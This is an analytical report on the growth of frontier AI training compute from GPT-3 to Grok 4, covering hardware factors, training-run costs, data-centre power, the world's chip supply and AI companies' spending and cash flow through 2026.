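### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 121 times the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 about four years earlier.

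Llama 3.1's side of the comparison is well documented, with 16,384 H100s at 989 TFLOP/s each, a utilisation of about 40% and 67 days of training. For GPT-3, the type of chip is clear. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, include power measurements that OpenAI made for GPT-3 on V100s in a Microsoft data centre. According to *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, the cluster had 10,000 of them. At 20% utilisation, that many V100s would have needed 14.5 days. The four ratios are then:

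- chip count: 16,384 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6
- speed per chip: 989 ÷ 125 = 7.9
- run length: 67 ÷ 14.5 = 4.6
- utilisation: 40% ÷ 20% = 2.0

On a logarithmic scale, speed per chip accounted for 43% of the growth, run length for 32%, utilisation for 15% and chip count for 10%. Together, these four factors make up the 121-fold increase, apart from rounding.

The split between chip count and run length depends on the figure of 10,000 chips, which the published calculations do little to confirm. *Astronomia ex machina* calculates a 13-day run, but it assumes 10,000 chips at 28 TFLOP/s each. *Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for estimating the energy use of training, does not use a chip count. It divides GPT-3's compute by the full rated speed of a V100 to get about 28,000 chip-days, equivalent to 310 chips for 90 days. At a more realistic 20% utilisation, the total is about 145,000 chip-days.

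The table shows how the shares change under three assumptions about GPT-3.

| GPT-3's training run | Chip count | Speed per chip | Run length | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, 14.5 days, 20% utilisation | 10% | 43% | 32% | 15% |
| 6,900 chips, 14 days, 30% utilisation | 18% | 43% | 33% | 6% |
| 5,000 chips, 29 days, 20% utilisation | 25% | 43% | 17% | 15% |

Chip count would reach its average share of 41% only if OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 2,300 V100s for two months. That seems unlikely, because the company had a cluster of 10,000.

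The pair differs from the average trend because of when each model appeared. GPT-3's cluster was already huge for its time, which left less room for chip count to grow. Pilz and colleagues describe systems with more than 10,000 chips as rare in 2019. GPT-3 also ran on a chip that was almost three years old and about to be replaced, while Meta used H100s, two generations later. If GPT-3 used 10,000 chips, chip count grew just 1.13× a year between the two models and speed per chip grew 1.65×. Run length grew 1.45× a year, close to the trend.

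### From Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 4

Grok 4, from July 2025, is the latest record-setting model with a public estimate of training compute. Its training used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B's a year earlier. Both models were trained on H100s, so chip speed contributed nothing to the increase.

Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 is 9.3 times Llama 3.1's total. The remaining factor of 1.4 is higher useful speed per chip, which could reflect better utilisation, FP8 training or errors in the estimates. Each range in the table runs from the figure for 100,000 chips to the figure for 200,000. Utilisation is relative to the 16-bit peak, so it would include any gain from FP8.

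| Factor | GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 4 | GPT-3 to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 1.6× (10%) | 6.1× to 12× (70% to 97%) | 10× to 20× (31% to 41%) |
| Speed per chip | 7.9× (43%) | 1× (0%) | 7.9× (28%) |
| Run length | 4.6× (32%) | 1.5× to 0.8× (16% to −10%) | 7.0× to 3.5× (26% to 17%) |
| Utilisation | 2.0× (15%) | 1.4× (13%) | 2.9× (14%) |
| Training compute | 121× | 13× | 1,600× |

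A negative share means that the factor shrank. If xAI used 200,000 chips, its run was shorter than Meta's.

The two comparisons split the growth in almost opposite ways, but combined over the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, the split is close to the average for frontier models. Chip speed accounted for 28% of the growth, compared with 27% in the breakdown of frontier models, and chip count accounted for 31% to 41%. Developers change chips every few years, and in between they can increase compute only by adding more chips or training for longer. The split over a short period therefore depends mostly on whether it includes a change of chip.

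These pairs also compare three different companies, which adds noise. For total compute, at least, the trend looks similar within single companies. Epoch AI found that the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each grew about 5× a year up to May 2024, and Meta's about 7×, with wide margins of error.

### What growth accounting leaves out

Faster chips are one reason developers bought more of them, so the factors in this breakdown are not independent. A chip that does more arithmetic per dollar makes a better model affordable, and a better model attracts customers and investors whose money pays for the next cluster. Pilz and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which investment paid for better infrastructure and the resulting AI systems drew in more investment. Some of the growth credited to chip count may therefore be an indirect effect of chip speed.

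But if chips had improved more slowly, developers could have made up part of the loss with larger clusters or longer runs, so the figure of 5.6 times less compute after five years without faster chips could be too high. It could be too low if investors had lost interest. The accounting can't show which effect is stronger. It also leaves out money, although Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* links the growth in all three factors to a surge in investment.

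Adding chips can also lower utilisation. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs training Llama 3.1 405B and kept the batch size the same, training became 1.86 times as fast. In a breakdown by factor, the doubling counts as growth in chip count and the shortfall counts as lower utilisation, even though adding chips caused both.

The split between more chips and faster chips depends partly on what counts as a chip, because NVIDIA sells two Blackwell dies as one GPU. If each GPU counts as one chip, Colossus 2 has 2.2 times as many chips as Colossus 1 had in early 2025, and each is about 2.5 times as fast. If each die counts as one, it has 4.4 times as many, and each is only about 1.26 times as fast. Total growth is the same either way, but counting dies raises the share due to chip count from 46% to 86%. This choice will heavily affect the breakdown as Blackwell runs enter the data.

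The sample includes only models that were among the largest when they came out, so the breakdown leaves out cases where a developer had the chips for a larger run but decided against it. For example, Transformer reports that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5.

Nearly all the numbers also come from a single database, run by Epoch AI. For models with known hardware, Epoch AI often calculates training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, assuming a utilisation rate where the real one is unknown. Compute and the product of the three factors therefore grow at similar rates partly by construction, so the match between 4.17× and 4.27× is weaker evidence than it looks. For models without reported details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. Those models count towards the total, but their estimates don't show how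 much of the compute came from chip speed, chip numbers or run length.

The cluster study, by Pilz and colleagues, isn't an independent check either. Three of its four authors list Epoch AI as an affiliation, and it takes the compute of the largest runs and the trend in run length from Epoch's work. Its chip counts are more independent, since they come mainly from company announcements and supercomputer rankings, and they support the finding that chip count was the largest factor.

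## What do larger runs cost, and can money, chips and power keep up?

The chips and electricity for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, according to the most detailed public estimate, and the cost of frontier runs has been rising about 3.5× a year. Money, chips and power have all kept up so far. But training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new AI chips, and this can continue only while the largest runs use a growing share of the world's chips or keep getting longer.

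### How to cost a run

A developer still owns its chips when a run ends, so the run should not bear their whole purchase price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge a run only for the value its chips lose while they work on it. They start from the price of a GPU, multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers, and so arrive at an installed cost of about twice the bare price. They then assume that this value falls 28% a year, because a dollar spent on newer chips buys 1.38 times as much speed each year. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly

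**value per chip at the start × chip-years × 0.32**

A chip-year is one chip working for a year, and 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38.

Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of the whole GPT-4 cluster at $800 million. According to the leaked figures, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, or roughly 6,500 chip-years. Dividing the purchase price by the number of chips gives $32,000 per installed chip. The A100 had been on sale for about two years when training began, so each chip was worth about $17,000 by then. Multiplying the three terms gives $35 million, and electricity adds a little more, which brings the total close to the published $40 million.

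A company that already has chips, and other work for them, can treat a run as a $40 million expense, but a newcomer first has to find $800 million, twenty times as much, or somebody willing to rent it a cluster.

By this method, AI chips account for an average of 44% of the cost of a run, other server components for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The method leaves out the data centre building, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data. Pricing every chip-hour at cloud rental rates instead roughly doubles the estimate. Cottier and colleagues think the higher estimate is too high for most frontier developers, which own their hardware or have private deals.

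Google's costs are harder to estimate because it did not sell its TPUs. For Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimated what the chips cost to make and what GPUs of similar speed would have sold for, and took a value in between. They arrived at $30 million, less than their estimate for GPT-4.

None of these figures includes the cost of staff. For four models (GPT-3, Meta's replication of it, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and failed attempts. Research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64% and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because they come from counting the contributors named on each paper and guessing how much of their time the model took, with a median of 20% for most models. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the number of contributors rose from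 25 to 284, while the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4× a year (90% confidence interval 2.0× to 2.9×) across 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when released. Estimating costs from cloud prices gave 2.5×, so the growth rate hardly depends on the method, although the estimated cost of a run does. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raised the rate to about 3×.

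Extending the 2.4× trend from GPT-4 gives a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Grok 4 was below that trend, which was at about $310 million in July 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus 1 cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. For Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours, the same depreciation method gives a hardware cost of about $150 million, and electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour would add perhaps $30 million. The total of about $180 million is rough because it rests on several estimates, and pricing the run at cloud rates could easily double it. Grok 4 took only about four times as many chip-hours as GPT-4 because each chip-hour did almost six times as much useful arithmetic.

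Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. That figure can be checked against two others. If training compute grows 5× a year and each dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance, the cost should grow by

**5 ÷ 1.49 = 3.4× a year**

This is close enough, given that the growth in compute dates from 2020 and the price trend only from 2023. Extra compute costs the same whether it comes from more chips or longer runs, because the cost depends on chip-hours.

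The newer rate is higher than 2.4× partly because it comes from a different set of models. The older sample includes all kinds of models, many of them trained on cheap TPUs. It also covers the years when developers moved to 16-bit tensor cores and got a large one-time gain in arithmetic per dollar.

### Price-performance rises in steps

The figure of 1.49× a year is an average over the chips buyers bought, weighted by spending, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Growth was very uneven. According to Epoch AI, price-performance rose only about 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over.

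To increase training compute 5× in a year, a developer must spend 4.7 times as much as the year before if price-performance improves by 6%, but only 2.5 times as much if it doubles. The price of an H100 fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so buyers had to wait for a new generation of chips to get much more compute for their money.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending in the last quarter of 2025 |
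|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $0.6 billion |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | $15.5 billion |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | $1.6 billion |

Amazon's and Google's chips look so cheap because the comparison uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the NVIDIA prices include NVIDIA's profit. An outside customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, but Google does get the lower cost for its own training runs.

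Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as its peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers scores no better. But Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, is three times as fast at four bits as at eight, so its score would be 50% higher if Epoch AI rated it at four bits rather than eight. Developers who train at eight or 16 bits would not get that extra performance.

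Progress was similar over a longer period. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and release prices doubled every 5.03 years. Speed therefore grew 1.62× a year and prices 1.15×, so performance per dollar grew about 1.41× a year.

### What the largest clusters cost and how much power they need

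Among the top ten AI supercomputers studied by Pilz and colleagues, hardware cost grew 1.9× a year from 2019 to 2025 and power needs grew 2.0×. Summit, the leader in January 2019, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts. Colossus 1, the leader in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 US households use. It had seven times as many chips as Summit and needed three times as much power per chip, 1.5 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment.

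Power use would have grown faster without better chips. The leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34× a year, almost entirely because operators installed new generations of chips. Cooling and power conversion use little electricity compared with the computers themselves, so improving them could add less than 5% a year to efficiency.

The cost of a cluster has grown more slowly than the cost of a run. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to longer runs and rising staff costs, but the 2.4× growth in run cost that they use for comparison excludes staff. Longer runs are enough to explain the difference, since a cluster that costs 1.9 times as much, used for 1.4 times as long, makes a run about 2.7 times as expensive. The cost estimates are also imprecise, with 90% expected to fall within a factor of three of the true cost.

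### The forecast that money would run out

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in *AI and Compute* that this growth was about to hit its limits. They used OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day.

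On that trend, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days of compute and cost more than $450 million. By October 2024, a single run would have cost a larger share of the US economy than a year of the Apollo programme did, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than the entire US gross domestic product. Even if chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

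Lohn and Musser found a similar limit in the supply of chips. They used a deliberately generous estimate that 35 million accelerators went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model that kept to the trend would have needed all of them for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years of their writing, and might already have broken.

They were right about that trend. Training compute has since fallen far below it. Training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than a quarter of what the trend had implied for the end of 2021. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took 5.8 million, while the trend implied more than six billion.

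But growth slowed much less than the brief's tone suggested, settling at 4× to 5× a year as spending kept rising to support it. Lohn and Musser also thought that traffic between chips might be the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could spread training over many more processors. The largest system they described had 4,480 GPUs, while training Grok 4 used at least 100,000.

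Epoch AI responded to the forecast in 2022 with a longer doubling time of six months, but it accepted the central point that compute could not keep growing much faster than Moore's law for many years. That argument still holds, though with later dates. If the cost of a training run grew 3.5× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a run would cost as much as today's annual US GDP by about 2034. Growth has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy far larger.

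CSET later argued that growth in the compute of the largest models was slowing and that talent was probably the bigger constraint for most AI researchers. That may be true of a typical university group, but it doesn't describe the leading companies well, as their spending on compute has since multiplied.

### The extrapolation to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from Colossus 1 to June 2030. By then, the leading supercomputer would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The table compares the extended trend, in H100-equivalents, with the largest site built or projected by each date.

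| Date | Extrapolated computing power | Chips | Power | Hardware cost | Largest site built or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0.6 GW | $14 billion | 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion | At least 1.5 million (Colossus 2) |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion | 3.7 million (Hyperion) |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion | Not yet known |

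Epoch AI projects that Hyperion, the site Meta is building, will reach this size in January 2028. From there, the leading site would need to grow only about 2× a year to reach 20 million by June 2030, less than the historical trend of 2.5×. Planned construction is therefore ahead of the extrapolation, though projected sites can be delayed or scaled back.

Power and cost are also ahead of the extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site in New Carlisle had about 1.1 gigawatts of power and had cost $35 billion by mid-2026. The extrapolation for June 2026 was 0.6 gigawatts and $14 billion. Including the building, which Pilz and colleagues price at $10 billion per gigawatt, raises the estimate to about $20 billion.

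Their 2030 total, including the building, is $290 billion, which may be too low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so nine would cost $342 billion.

The two million chips are the easiest requirement to meet. Each would have to be ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, which is about the speed chips would reach if they kept improving by 36% a year from Blackwell Ultra. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the world could produce between 7 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the leading site would take 1% to 27% of a year's production. The range is wide because they were unsure how many chips NVIDIA made in 2024 and how fast production could grow.

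They expect power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial site that needed several gigawatts. Permits, transformers and local opposition could delay such a site. Their concern was reasonable in early 2025, when no campus above one gigawatt was known to exist, but sites have since grown faster than they assumed. The record for power in a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If it kept doubling at that rate from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts, it would reach 9 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

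This projection is uncertain because it relies on only two years of records. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so anyone planning a much larger one for the end of 2028 would have to start soon. A developer could also avoid needing such a large site by training one model across several sites, as Google already does.

### A growing share of the world's chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, when the H100 went into mass production. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips. NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

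Two other figures suggest that 2.5× is about right. Capital spending by the largest data centre owners has grown about 1.7× a year and price-performance 1.49×, which multiply to about 2.5×.

Training compute has grown 5× a year, while the world's stock of chips has grown 2.5× a year. A run's compute is the stock of chips, times the share of the stock that the run uses, times the length of the run (at a given utilisation). Share times length must therefore double every year. If runs lengthen by 1.4× a year, the share has to grow about 1.4× a year as well, and if runs have stopped getting longer, the share has to double every year.

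That has been easy so far because the shares were small. Grok 4 used 100,000 to 200,000 H100s in the first half of 2025, or 1% to 2% of the world's AI chips, which were then equivalent to about ten million H100s. If the largest run's share doubled every year from 1.5%, it would reach 12% in mid-2028 and nearly 100% in mid-2031. If runs kept getting longer, the share would grow more slowly and would not reach 12% until 2031.

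Any single company has only part of the world's AI compute, so its training runs would reach a limit well before they used 100% of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. The total is probably still below half when the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included. The rest serves cloud customers, smaller developers, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social networks.

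These shares are uncertain. Nobody publishes the number of chips in operation, so the estimate depends on how long buyers are assumed to take to install their chips. The world total is 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. For OpenAI, the main evidence is the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because chips also became more efficient, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025.

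The same analysis uses a simple example to illustrate how long the leading companies could keep this up. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total.

### How developers divide their compute

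Even at a leading company, final training runs use a small part of the computing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to final runs, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion running its models for users. Final runs were therefore about 7% of the total, other research 66% and serving users 26%.

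The research total is an interpretation, because the press reports give $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over several years without explaining exactly what either figure covers.

Other developers also use most of their research compute for work other than final runs. Final runs took about 23% of it at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. Anthropic projected that in 2025 it would spend $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving users, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses, according to Epoch AI.

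Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, far less than the tenfold ratio at OpenAI. But their figure covers work towards one model, while OpenAI's research budget also covers ideas that may never end up in a product.

This division means that companies could make final runs much larger by taking compute from experiments. OpenAI has recently done the opposite. It increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4, but not with GPT-5. Epoch AI argues that growth could resume quickly as companies acquire more compute relative to the size of their runs.

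### Spending and cash flow

Five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they pay for much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Their combined spending rose from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

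Their cash spending on property and equipment has risen about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out, while the cash their businesses generate has risen 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June that spending would overtake the cash generated around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), this happened in the second quarter.

By early 2026, Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in. If the trends up to then continued, Amazon would soon do the same, but Microsoft would not until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

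A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a data centre at once but deducts the cost from its profits over several years. All five companies remain profitable. When free cash flow is negative, however, further growth depends on savings or outside financing. FactSet (2026) describes a shift to debt, new shares and large leases, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity.

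Developers' own computing bills are growing even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about 4× a year, and OpenAI's about 3×. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Why growth could continue

Customers are paying for a good part of this. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Because their revenue is growing at least as fast as their computing bills, these companies can outbid other users of chips. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was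 unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Labs can also still bid for many more chips. At the end of 2025, more than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five leading labs, and those labs used only a small part of their own compute for final training runs. A run's share of the world total could double three times before it matched the share OpenAI held then.

Supply may also grow faster than the recent average. Nvidia's Rubin chips are only now entering the figures, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. More efficient inference could also free chips for training. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw compute grew 2.6×, so each chip that serves users now does more.

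### Why growth could slow

Demand from users may absorb those gains. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens grows 3× to 4× a year, while demand for them grows about 10×, though they call the comparison difficult. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not meeting demand for compute, and GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A long training run becomes more expensive when its chips could earn that much from customers instead.

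More money also cannot immediately produce more chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Processors were not scarce. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. If memory stays scarce, part of each year's larger budget will go to higher memory prices instead of more computation.

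The largest risk is that spending stops growing so fast. The table shows how quickly the computing power of chips sold each year would grow if spending growth slowed and price-performance kept improving 1.49× a year. The last column shows the factor by which the largest run's share of the chips, or its length, would have to grow each year to keep training compute growing 5× a year.

| Growth in spending on chips | Growth in new computing power | Growth needed from larger shares or longer runs |
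|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year, as recently | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| 1.23× a year, in line with operating cash flow | 1.8× | 2.7× |
| None | 1.49× | 3.4× |

The installed stock would follow with a delay, because old chips keep working. But if the share has to grow 2.7× a year, it would rise from 1.5% to 12% in about two years, compared with three years at the recent pace of spending.

Once the leading companies have most of the world's chips, growth in their compute becomes much more expensive to sustain. To keep it at 4× a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7× a year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of what the world economy now produces in a year. Josh You, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis of the labs' shares, thinks spending on that scale is feasible only if AI starts to speed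 up economic growth dramatically.

Even if that doesn't happen, You does not expect progress to stop. Companies that spent the same amount every year would still add chips to their stock, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and developers could keep training new models with the compute they had. Training compute would still grow, but at closer to the rate at which chips improve.
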